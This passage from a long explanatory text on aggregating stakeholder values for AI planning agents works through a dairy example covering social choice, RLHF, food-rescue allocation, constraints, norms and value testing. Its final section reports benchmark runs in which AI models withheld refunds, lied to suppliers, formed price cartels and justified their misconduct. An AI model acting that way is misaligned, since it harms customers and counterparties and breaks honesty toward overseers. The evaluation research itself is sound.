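Medians are harder to manipulate than means. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third person lowers the mean from 5 to 4, closer to her own rating, but the median stays at 6. If people only want to bring a single combined rating closer to their own, they can't gain by misreporting when the median is used. At the dairy, however, the median weight for access is 0.2 whatever the villagers answer, so their real views have no more effect than exaggerated ones.

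Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can greatly change an egalitarian consensus, because the most extreme answers determine it. Asking people to weight values instead of scoring plans can limit the damage. Plan C scores between 0.4 and 0.5 on every value, so no group can give it less than 0.4 by misreporting its weights. No group can therefore gain by misreporting when the cooperative chooses the plan with the highest minimum score. If people scored the plans directly, the members could give B and C zero and get plan A.

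### Hidden voting rules in AI training

Developers often combine people's judgements without thinking of it as voting. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers. Software learns a score that fits these comparisons, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the people disagree, the score has to combine their views somehow.

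Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the method deliberately, using *social choice theory*, the study of collective decisions. They expect the result to be fairer, leave out fewer relevant facts and be more widely accepted. In one of their proposals, jurors rank each set of answers, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings before training. In another, software learns to predict how individuals would rate an answer and simulates a vote among a representative sample. This would require better predictions of individuals than those from the digital twins described earlier.

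Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a voting rule could combine rankings of a system's outputs based on ethical principles instead of people's preferences, with one ranking for each principle. At the dairy, ranking the plans by income, access and rest would give the same rankings as those of the members, villagers and staff, respectively. Arrow's theorem would therefore also apply to one person weighing these three values, as long as she used only the plans' rankings on each value.

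*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed. One result is that the logistic model used in standard training ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule would, if the software has unlimited comparisons and can give any answer any score. A developer who pooled everyone's choices between the dairy's plans and fitted such a model would in effect hold a Borda election, and plan A would win.

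The Borda rule has a reputation for favouring bland compromises over options that some people love and others hate. This tendency doesn't help plan C, because two of the three groups put plan A first. The rule's sensitivity to near-copies is more worrying, because a language model can express the same answer in many slightly different ways, and the number of versions in the training data may affect which answer gets the best score. Developers often reduce each comparison to the majority's opinion before training, which replaces the Borda rule with *Copeland's rule*. Copeland's rule scores each option by how many others it beats by majority vote, and it also selects plan A.

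Halpern and colleagues add two qualifications to the case for social choice. First, an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a trained model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Second, the goal is fair behaviour after training, which fair scores don't guarantee. A small error in the scores can have a large effect when training optimises strongly for the highest score. A planner that searches thousands of delivery plans for the highest total could magnify errors in the same way.

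### Stakeholders vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let stakeholders build the rule for distributing donated food at a real charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh. The charity collected surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff chose an organisation to receive each donation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and volunteers drove the food there. On busy days, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food where people needed it most might mean longer drives for the volunteers, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

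Over a year, the researchers worked with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one. Fifteen of the 23 completed all the individual sessions. The people who ate the food didn't take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the charity operated. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The dairy's villagers would be in the same position if a shopkeeper answered for them.

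Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to healthy food and recent donations. Software estimated from the answers how much weight each person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. The researchers then tested the estimated model and the written rules on 50 new questions and asked each participant which represented them better, without saying which was which.

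Fifteen people chose between a model learned from their comparisons of cases and rules they had written themselves. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their rules. Among the 14 with results for both, the learned models matched an average of 83% of answers and the written rules 78%. One person from a recipient organisation chose his own rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should follow principles, not case-by-case choices. A staff member gave priority to need when she wrote rules, but to travel time and the date of the last donation when she compared cases. She decided the comparisons were closer to what mattered in practice.

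For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about eight times as much influence as a donor. Participants favoured the staff mainly because the staff knew the whole operation.

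Lee and colleagues tested the rule on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled in 2018.

| | Staff decisions | Collective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 to 100, higher is less equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

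Donations were distributed more equally and went to poorer areas, while the median trip became slightly shorter, so the earlier distribution wasn't necessary to keep trips short. Part of the improvement may come from the simulation, which checked opening hours and the type of food but couldn't account for whether an organisation would have turned a delivery down. The test also compared the rule only with past decisions and random choice. It therefore doesn't show what participation added, since a rule written by the staff alone might have done just as well.

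Every participant said that the process had made them trust the charity and the rule more, or see them as fairer. Some came to appreciate how hard the dispatchers' decisions were. The staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations, and that volunteers minded long drives less than the staff had assumed. However, one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little its staff cared about poverty, income and food access, the factors she considered most important.

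Almost everyone wanted a human dispatcher to make the final choice from the rule's top twelve recommendations. The twelve often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

When the paper was written, the researchers had not yet deployed the system, and they planned to include the people who received the food. Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models, and Ariel Procaccia, who worked on *WeBuildAI*, also co-wrote the 2026 survey. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* criticises the approach itself, using the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hinder progress towards social justice. A family can rank the available schools but can't use the ranking to say that they should all be better. Likewise, a villager who ranks plans A, B and C can't use her ranking to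 ask why the cooperative doesn't keep more cows.

### Unequal stakes, vetoes and rights

The food-rescue participants based people's influence on what they knew. The cooperative could instead base it on what people stand to lose, or on how many people each group contains. Each of these approaches departs from *anonymity*, the principle that a result shouldn't change if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this democratic principle should apply to AI systems.

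Small differences in influence can change which plan is chosen. If the members counted 1.1 times instead of once, plan A would have the highest total. The cooperative should therefore set each group's influence before anyone sees the results. If the villagers' score already shows that they gain more from plan B than the members lose, the cooperative should not also give them extra influence for having more at stake, because that would count the same fact twice.

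A veto protects a group that would otherwise lose every vote. As with value dams, the threshold can determine the result. If each group can block any plan it scores below 0.4, only plan C remains. If the threshold is 0.45, no plan remains. A group that prefers the fallback also has a reason to block every plan.

Rights protect people regardless of how anyone votes. The norm of meeting half of each village's demand could become a right. The cooperative would still have to choose between plan C, which a majority prefers, and plan B, which has the higher total. A right should cover something that people may not trade away on someone else's behalf. If every strong preference became a right, the rights would conflict, and the cooperative would have to weigh them against each other after all.

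### Bargaining over the plan

Osman lists negotiation and argumentation as alternatives to combining value systems by formula. A bargain lasts only if everyone prefers it to what would happen without one, so this fallback limits which bargains can last. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback.

If a failed negotiation left every group with a score of 0, the products would be 0.106 for plan A, 0.111 for B and 0.103 for C, so plan B would win. If every group could fall back on a score of 0.25, plan C would win. If the manager would run plan A without an agreement, the members and staff would lose by accepting B or C, so the agent would stay with A. Bargaining among people with unequal power can produce an agreement that reflects that power more than anyone's values.

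Bargaining has an advantage over voting on a fixed list, because people can invent new options. If the dairy alternated between plans A and B, the scores would average 0.52 for the members, 0.535 for the villagers and 0.46 for the staff. Every group scores this higher than plan C, so they might all agree to it. The residents of Village Two could ask for some crates in the plan A weeks as a condition of accepting, or offer to pay more for a guaranteed delivery. A vote could select such a deal only if someone had already put it on the list.

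### A value system that nobody holds

The mean weights at the dairy, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, put access first, although the members and the staff each gave it only 0.2 and the villagers gave it 0.8. No group would recognise the mean weights as its own values. Combining groundings can produce even stranger results. Lera-Leri and colleagues mention that people in some cultures show respect at a funeral by wearing black and in others by wearing white. Averaging their judgements might treat both colours as neutral, which would miss what each culture means by respect.

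Liscio and colleagues therefore suggest looking for several consensuses when people fall into distinct groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' software for grouping people with similar priorities could help identify these groups, and each could then have its own agent. But the members, villagers and staff share the same 400 crates of milk, so separate agents would only move the dispute from the people to the agents. Conitzer and colleagues warn that AI systems with different goals might come into conflict.

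People can accept a joint decision that doesn't match their own values, as the losing side in an election often does. Whether they accept it depends partly on how the cooperative makes the decision. Liscio and colleagues hold that people must be able to consent to the process and have a clear way to challenge its results, which matters most for a group that keeps losing.

Not calling the result a shared value system also helps. If the cooperative kept each group's scores separate, it could tell the members that it chose plan C because every other plan left some group worse off than the worst-off group under C. The members could disagree with that reason, but the cooperative would not be claiming that they actually cared more about access than about income.

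## Building the chosen values into the planner

Suppose the cooperative's board agrees on a compromise. Each village must get at least half the milk it needs, the dairy must keep 80 crates in reserve for a poor week, and the agent should earn as much as it can within those limits. The developer can build a value into the agent in five places.

| Place | Mechanism | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
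| Objective | Serving the value adds to the total that the planner maximises | Somebody has to set an exchange rate | A small change in the rate flips the plan from one extreme to the other |
| Hard constraint | The planner rejects any plan that misses a limit | Doing better than the limit earns nothing | Deliveries stop exactly at the limit, or no plan qualifies |
| Choice among candidate plans | A second step scores or filters finished plans | Every plan or result needs a label | The best plan was never a candidate |
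| Norms for several agents | Rules restrict what each agent may do | Somebody has to predict the effect of each rule | Agents respond in ways that nobody modelled |
| Written instructions | A language model reads the values as text | Writing is cheap, but checking is expensive | The same text leads to different decisions |

### The dairy's week as a programme

An optimiser needs a *mathematical programme*, which consists of quantities to choose, a formula to maximise and limits to respect. Let $p$ be the crates the dairy produces this week and $s$ the crates in the cold store at the end of it. Let $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the crates it sends to the chain, Village One and Village Two. If the cold store starts empty, the programme is

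$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & 50x_0 - 12.5s \\
\text{subject to}\quad & p = x_0 + x_1 + x_2 + s, \qquad p \le 400 \\
& 60 \le x_1 \le 120, \qquad 40 \le x_2 \le 80 \\
& s \ge 80, \qquad x_0 \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Income is in the objective, and access is a constraint. The best solution is to produce 400 crates, send 60 to one village and 40 to the other, store 80 and sell 220 to the chain. This is plan C, which no value weights could select. This version leaves out rest, which would need additional variables for shifts and working hours, so the packers' night work doesn't count against a plan.

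Solvers also output *shadow prices*, which show how much the objective would change if a limit moved by one unit. Here, raising a village's minimum by one crate costs 50 euros of margin, and holding one more crate in reserve costs 62.50 euros. The board can use these prices to judge whether its limits are worth the lost margin.

Suppose the developer puts access into the objective by adding $v$ euros for every crate that goes to a village, and keeps the minimums. If $v$ is below 50, the plan stays the same. Above 50, both villages get everything they need, and the margin falls to 5,000 euros. When the agent had only three plans to choose from, the switch came at 100 euros, because moving from plan A to plan B also meant putting 112 crates into the cold store.

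The developer can avoid this jump by valuing each village's first crates more than its last ones. If crates up to half of a village's demand are valued at 80 euros each, those from there to three quarters at 55, and the rest at 30, the planner stops at three quarters of demand, which is 90 crates for Village One and 60 for Village Two. Ordinary solvers can handle these steps as long as the value per crate only decreases. However, the board would then have to justify three exchange rates.

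### When no plan meets every minimum

The minimums add up to 180 crates. If illness in the herd cuts production to 150, the programme has no solution, and a solver will report this without suggesting a plan.

One remedy is to relax the minimums in an order the board has set in advance. Suppose the villages take priority over the reserve. The planner first measures each village's shortfall as a share of its minimum and makes the larger of the two as small as possible. It then holds that result fixed while it minimises the reserve's shortfall, and holds both fixed while it maximises income. With 150 crates, the villages still get their 100 and the reserve drops to 50. With 80 crates, the reserve is empty and the villages get 48 and 32, which is 80% of each one's minimum.

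A common shortcut is to replace each minimum with a penalty for missing it. This takes only one calculation, but the penalty has to be large enough. If the planner loses 40 euros for each crate a village is short, it will sell that crate to the chain for 50, even in weeks when there is plenty of milk.

The other remedy is for the agent to ask a person, who can do things that aren't in the programme, such as buying milk from a rival dairy. The developer then has to specify when the agent must ask.

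*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for self-driving vehicles. Engineers already define an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself safely. The paper adds the goals that the vehicle may decide on its own to sacrifice, and calls the result a *value-aligned operational design domain*. This domain has conditions for entering it, conditions that must stay true while the vehicle is in it, and conditions for leaving it. Each condition has a required level of confidence, and the exit conditions also specify who takes over.

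| Part | The paper's example on a motorway | A version for the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may trade off | Emissions, travel time and smooth traffic | Income and the reserve, but not the villages' minimums |
| Entry | No plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds | A stock count and milk forecast less than a day old |
| Must stay true | Normal traffic, and no exit within 30 seconds | No disease alert, and both village roads open |
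| Exit | 85% confidence that the trip will run more than 20% over time: ask the driver | 10% chance that a village will miss its minimum: ask a person |
| | 70% confidence that the vehicle must leave within 30 seconds: hand over control | Forecast or stock data missing: hand over the week's plan |

The dairy's first exit condition uses a much lower probability than the motorway example because a village needs time to find other milk. A driver loses little if the car waits until a delay is almost certain.

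In Rakow and colleagues' design, a vehicle that hands over a decision also estimates how late an answer would still be useful, prepares a fallback in case none comes, and explains the conflict in terms the recipient can understand. If the villages get their text message on Wednesday, the dairy's agent might ask on Tuesday morning and apply the board's order of relaxation if nobody has replied by the evening. The choice of recipient matters too, because a manager who wants to please the chain may relax the villages' minimums first. The exit condition could also require a villager's agreement.

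The paper proposes a design but doesn't report a trial of it, and it doesn't settle what counts as upholding a priority over time. One suggestion is a pattern such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled, but a vehicle could satisfy that and still ignore the environment on every trip through a town.

### Rewards for an agent that learns

A learned policy gets its values from the rewards used in training. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues design these rewards in two steps. They first write an ethical reward, separate from the reward for the agent's own task. They then calculate how much weight the ethical reward needs so that the policy with the highest total reward is ethical and does as well on the agent's task as any ethical policy can.

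At the dairy, the ethical reward could be −1 in any week when a village gets less than half its demand, and 0 otherwise. If this reward has a weight of $w$ euros, plan A is worth $18{,}000 - w$, plan B 4,000 and plan C 10,000, so plan C is the best of the three whenever $w$ is above 8,000. The earlier proof still holds, because its weights applied to the plans' scores for access, whereas this penalty depends on whether a plan breaks a norm.

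Such a guarantee holds only under the conditions assumed in the calculation. Suppose the developer sets the penalty at 8,500 euros to be safe, and the chain then pays four euros more per crate. Plan A is now worth 10,940 euros after the penalty and plan C 10,880, so an agent that keeps learning would go back to leaving Village Two without milk. Training may also end before the agent finds the best policy. For large problems, the calculation takes a lot of computing, because it has to compare the policies that could be best under different weights. A hard limit on what the agent may order or ship doesn't depend on the price, so it makes sense to keep one even when the rewards look right.

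### Choosing plans by what the agent has neglected

Some agents only need to pick from a library of ready-made plans. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) let such an agent track how well it has recently served each value. Their example is a care robot that chooses meals for an elderly person according to four values: desire, health, wealth and sustainability.

As with the simulated refugees' needs, each value $v$ has a fixed target $T(v)$ and a current level $S(v)$ that falls over time. The designer labels each step of each plan with its effects. For example, eating pizza lowers health by 5, and walking to the pizzeria raises it by 4. The robot adds up the effects of each complete meal plan, works out the levels that would result, and picks the plan that minimises

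$$\sum_{v} \text{sal}(v)\,\big(\max\{T(v) - S(v),\ 0\}\big)^2$$

Here $\text{sal}(v)$ is the value's salience, or how relevant it is to the task. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones, and a value above its target adds nothing. The robot must compare complete plans because early choices limit later ones. For instance, it can walk only to the local pizzeria, and only in good weather. When it can't know the weather, it averages the effects of walking and driving.

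In the paper's main example, all targets are 100, all four values are equally salient, and the levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza, but by the printed numbers it should have chosen the frozen meal, which leaves a total of 6,554, compared with 9,521 for the pizza. The frozen meal is better for health, wealth and sustainability. The pizza is better only for desire, which is already above its target, so more of it doesn't help. The printed levels may contain a mistake, but the example is a good reason to work through a few cases by hand before trusting a solver.

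The dairy could use the same method. Suppose the targets are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for access and 0.4 for rest, and each week's new level is halfway between the old level and the plan's score. After many weeks of plan A, the levels match its scores of 0.9 for income, 0.2 for access and 0.5 for rest. The next week's options are as follows.

| Next plan | Income level | Access level | Rest level | Sum of squared shortfalls |
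|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | **0** |
| C | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.0225 |

The agent chooses plan B to make up for the neglect, then plan C every week after that. A weighted sum with fixed weights would pick the same plan no matter how long the villages had been neglected.

The speed at which levels fall now matters as much as the targets, and Cranefield and colleagues leave the designer to choose it. If access fell by only a tenth of the gap each week, a village could go without milk for several weeks before the agent reacted. Their model also requires that conflicting values never both be important at the same time, so it cannot represent the dairy's central problem. Their solver handled 370 constraints in about a quarter of a second, but they leave larger problems to future work.

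### Filtering actions by the facts they bring about

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) adds values to STRIPS, a planning method from 1971. In STRIPS, a state is a set of facts that are currently true. An action lists the facts that must be true or false beforehand and the facts it makes true or false. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

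Wyner and colleagues give each agent a *value profile*, which sets a threshold for every value. The agent rates each fact on each value, and a fact is acceptable if each rating is at least the threshold for that value. In their example, the thresholds for two values are 2 and 1. A fact with ratings of 1 and 2 is unacceptable because it falls below the first threshold, even though it exceeds the second. The planner may not use any action that makes an unacceptable fact true.

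Such a filter is easy to explain, because the agent can name the fact that ruled out an action. It also suits people who want a plan that is good enough on every value rather than one with the best total. However, it doesn't rank the acceptable plans. And because facts are either true or false, a shop with one crate of milk counts the same as a shop with fifty.

A more serious problem is that unacceptable facts can persist. Suppose Village Two's shop is already empty on Monday. Selling the remaining milk to the chain doesn't make the shop empty, so the action passes the filter. Wyner and colleagues offer a stricter version, in which an action must remove any unacceptable fact among its preconditions. But selling to the chain doesn't require an empty shop, so it passes this test too. The dairy would have to make "Village Two has milk" part of the goal.

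The paper's prototype handles a toy problem with four facts. A real dairy would need ratings for many more facts, and somebody would have to keep them up to date.

### Norms that bind several agents

The cooperative can't rewrite the chain's purchasing agent or the haulier's routing agent, but it can ask both businesses to accept shared rules, such as a ban on increasing an order after Wednesday. Researchers have tried to calculate which rules best serve a set of values.

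Montes and Sierra search for norms by simulation. Their tax example has 12 adjustable numbers: a tax rate and a share of the proceeds for each of five wealth groups, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. The program starts with random settings, simulates the society under each, and scores the final state. A *genetic algorithm* then combines numbers from high-scoring settings into new settings, keeps the best of the old, and repeats. The scores come from predicted outcomes, so a rule that sounds fair but works badly should score poorly. After the search, the designer can calculate how much each norm contributes and how well norms tuned for one value serve another.

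The result is only as reliable as the simulated behaviour. In the tax example, the simulated evaders try to evade tax regardless of the fine, so a higher fine can make them poorer but can't deter them. A similar simulation for the dairy might assume that the chain's agent orders the same amount under every rule, but a real agent might respond to a ban on late increases by ordering too much on Tuesday.

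Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, select norms from a list without simulation. People first rate, from −1 to 1, how praiseworthy it is to do or skip an action with respect to each value. An obligation then promotes a value by half the difference between the two ratings. In the paper's example, agents find rubbish in their path, and the society ranks civility above timeliness. Cleaning the rubbish scores 0.8 for civility and skipping it scores 0, so an obligation to clean promotes civility by 0.4. Cleaning also takes time, so the obligation demotes timeliness by 0.5.

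The paper turns the ranking into numbers, so that civility counts twice as much as timeliness. The obligation to clean rubbish in one's path scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean all visible rubbish scores 0, and permission to kick it aside scores −1. A solver picks the highest-scoring combination of norms that don't contradict or duplicate each other. In this example, it selects the obligation to clean rubbish in one's path.

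This needs far less computing than a simulation, but the factor of two comes from the paper's formula, not from the society. The same ranking also fits other weights that would lead to different rules. If civility counted for more than five times as much as timeliness, agents would have to clean up everything they saw, and if it counted for less than 1.25 times as much, the best choice would be to have no rule.

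*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) optimises norms for several values at once, including those of different groups of agents, instead of combining them into a single total. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* would let the agents negotiate the norms themselves. Each agent would predict the effects of a proposal and compare them with its own priorities, but people would still decide what each value means. A party with more bargaining power, such as a chain that buys most of the dairy's milk, would probably get the rules it wanted.

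### Written values and language models

The easiest way to give a language-model agent the board's decision is to write an instruction to keep both villages supplied, hold a reserve, and otherwise earn as much as possible. The agent then has to work out what "supplied" means each week while also reading orders, complaints and requests. The chain might write that its order is urgent and must come first, and the agent has no written rule for how much weight to give such a message.

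In Long and colleagues' Beer Game study, agents placed different orders under identical instructions, and some of the older models broke even basic ordering rules. The study didn't test moral values. But an ordering rule is easier to follow than a sentence about keeping villages supplied, so the dairy has little reason to rely on the sentence alone.

A safer design gives the formal part to other software. The language model reads the messages and proposes inputs, such as a change in the chain's order, and the weekly programme calculates the plan. A separate *checker*, which can be a few lines of ordinary code, then confirms that the crates add up and that the plan meets every minimum, and blocks the plan if either check fails. One design in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* lets the language model override the formula's recommendation. If the dairy allowed this, the checker would have to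 run after the override, because checking the original plan would not verify what the lorries carry.

The checker can't verify its inputs. Suppose the model misreads a message about a school holiday and cuts Village Two's demand from 80 crates to 20. The minimum, half of demand, then falls from 40 crates to 10, so a delivery of 10 passes. The minimums should therefore be set in crates, not as a share of the model's estimate, and kept in a file that the model can read but not change. A person should approve any change to that file. Some instructions, such as being polite to the shopkeeper, can't be written as formulas, and for those the dairy still depends on the text.

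### The record behind each plan

The people of Village Two will want to know why they got 40 crates. Rakow and colleagues build explanations from three parts: what the agent was trying to achieve, what it believed about the situation, and what it and others did. One week's record for the dairy might look like this.

| Entry | Village Two's delivery |
|---|---|
| Facts used | 400 crates of milk, empty cold store, demand of 80 crates |
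| Limits in force | Half of each village's demand and 80 crates in reserve, with the date of the board's decision |
| Decision | 40 crates |
| Why not more | Each further crate would cost 50 euros of margin, and the objective gives no credit above the minimum |
| What would change it | A higher minimum, or a subsidy of more than 50 euros a crate |
| Exceptions | None; the agent met every limit and handed nothing over |

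The optimiser and the checker should produce these entries as they run. A language model can turn the entries into plain sentences, but if it explains a decision without the entries, it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation.

The record also has to contain the facts that turn out to matter, which are hard to predict. Rakow and colleagues describe a cyclist who complains that a vehicle frightened her. If the vehicle logged only speed and distance, nobody may be able to tell that splashing water was the problem, so they suggest logging more kinds of facts as complaints come in. A complaint might likewise lead the dairy to record when the lorry arrived, because milk that reaches the shop after closing time doesn't help anybody that day.

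The chain may object to publishing what it pays, and villagers don't need the solver's output. The cooperative could publish the limits, the deliveries and the reasons, and let an outside auditor see the prices. A villager who thinks the demand figure of 80 crates is too low can then challenge it, using the shopkeeper's count of customers who left without milk as evidence.

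## Testing the agent and revising its values

The dairy's agent now has an objective, firm limits and a record of its reasons. The cooperative should test how it behaves before putting it in charge of the lorries. The agent may fail to do what the board decided, follow the board's decisions but harm somebody the board never considered, or make a choice that depends on a slightly inaccurate number. Each problem needs its own tests. For example, checking that the agent respects every limit may not reveal that its plans keep the neighbours awake.

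| Question | Suitable methods | A failure at the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent follow the stated values? | Checks against requirements, value alignment verification, conflict scenarios, long simulations | Village Two gets 30 crates when its minimum is 40 |
| Do the stated values harm somebody left out? | Long simulations, staged release, monitoring by group | Every score looks good, but lorries arrive at five in the morning |
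| Does the choice survive small errors? | Sensitivity analysis | A tiny change in one weight moves 140 crates |

### Checking plans against requirements

The checker already confirms each week's plan before the lorries leave. The developer can also run the planner on hundreds of invented weeks, including weeks when the herd is ill, a road is closed or the stock count is missing.

Often nobody knows the right plan for such a week, but people can still test the planner by saying how its plan should change when the data change. If the developer swaps the two villages' names and figures in the data, their deliveries should swap too. If the dairy has more milk, neither village should get less. A planner that fails either test contains a mistake.

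The dairy's optimiser always gives the same answer for the same invented week, so one run per week is enough. An agent that relies on a language model may give different answers from one run to the next. If it broke a minimum one week in twenty, at random, it would pass all ten weeks of a ten-week test 60% of the time. The developer would need 59 weeks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in twenty.

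### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum look for the shortest set of questions that can show whether an agent shares a person's values, much as a driving test samples a few situations. They count an agent as aligned, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

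Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the best result achievable from state $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the result of following the agent's policy $\pi$ from that state, both measured by the person's values.

If the agent maximises a weighted sum, each of its choices rules out some weights, as the villagers' choices did. The tester can drop many possible questions because the answers to others already settle them. If the cooperative had kept the mean weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which put plan B first, the tester would need to ask only whether the agent prefers B to A. No weights put plan C first, so any weighted-sum agent that prefers B to A will choose B from the three plans.

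This result covers only those three plans. An agent with the villagers' weights would also prefer plan B to plan A. But if a broken lorry made plan B impossible, that agent would choose plan C, while an agent with the mean weights would choose plan A. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. Those conditions are hard to meet for a language model that places different orders in identical games, since its answer to a question may not predict its later choices.

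A small tolerance in points can also allow a large shortfall in crates. Under the mean weights, plan A scores 0.01 less than plan B, so an agent that picks plan A passes with a tolerance of 0.01, even though the villages would get 40 crates instead of 180. Setting the tolerance in crates would be safer than setting it in points, because villagers can judge a number of crates.

### Conflict scenarios and Agent-ValueBench

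A developer can learn little about an agent's priorities from a week with plenty of milk, because the agent can serve one value without sacrificing another. The developer should therefore test the agent with shortages and add pressure, such as a message from the chain calling its order urgent.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea on a large scale. The researchers built 394 small software environments in which an agent can read and change data, and wrote 4,335 tasks that each set two values against each other. The values come from 28 psychological lists of values, including Schwartz's. The task description doesn't mention the conflict, so the agent meets it only while working. Psychologists checked each task and its two example solutions, one for each value. A language model then graded what the agent paid attention to, how it interpreted the evidence and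 what it did. The researchers calculated how strongly each agent acted on each value, and used a version of the logistic choice model to rank its priorities.

In more than 60,000 test runs, 14 models showed fairly similar priorities. On a list of 14 everyday values, for instance, ten models put family loyalty first or second, and all 14 models ranked privacy twelfth or lower. A company that uses models from different suppliers may therefore find that their leanings don't balance out.

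The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, also affected the scores. The researchers ran three of the models in four harnesses. In 74% of 93 comparisons, changing the harness moved a value's score by more than one point, and in 26% by more than two. Dong and colleagues compare these shifts with the gaps between the models' overall averages, which were at most 1.25 points. This comparison overstates the harness's importance, because averages differ less than scores for single values do. On the everyday list, the highest and lowest models were between 1.6 and 4.5 points apart on each value. Still, a dairy that tested a model in one harness and deployed it in another would not have tested the agent it deployed.

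The researchers also tried to make each model rank five moral values in an order as far as possible from its usual one. Instructions in the prompt put an average of 1.3 values in exactly the right place, compared with 3.7 for a *skill*, a package of instructions loaded by the harness. The skill figure uses the best of three harnesses for each model, whereas the prompt was tested with only a basic one, so part of the gap may come from having more attempts. If skills work this well, the board could use one to install its priorities, but so could anyone else with access to the harness.

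Dong and colleagues warn that people could misuse such tests to steer agents towards bad values. They want the tests to remain descriptive audits under human supervision, not become targets for optimisation. The scores would also be a poor basis for certifying an agent, because the grading deliberately treats both values in a conflict alike. It shows which value an agent favours but doesn't set a passing score.

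### A year with a vending machine

Some behaviour appears only after an agent has made many decisions. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2* that resembles the dairy's problem on a small scale. The agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock out of storage and sets prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may arrive late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the two-dollar daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

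Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of whether an agent can run a business reliably over a long period. The instructions tell the agent to maximise profits and that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The score doesn't measure honesty, so evaluators have to look for evidence of it in what the agents wrote and did.

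| Model | Average final balance alone (dollars) | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8,018 | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a price cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,937 | Much the same |
| GPT-5.5 | 7,524 | Quoted real prices and paid refunds, but joined price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | Invented rival quotes, joined price schemes, paid almost no refunds |
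| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,619 | Paid refunds, broke two truces |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | Didn't collude, but kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | Didn't collude, but hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | Didn't collude, but invented price histories |

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models and xAI makes Grok. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had in fact bought from competitors, and it ordered from that supplier only once more, but the lie got it a 40% discount. In its review of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successes.

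Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that the model behaved better than earlier ones, and that price-fixing was the only one of their bad behaviours left. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called another Claude model a step back. Fable 5 misbehaved and justified doing so. An agent's account of its motives is therefore weak evidence of good conduct, and the dairy should check its agent's explanations against what it does with the crates.

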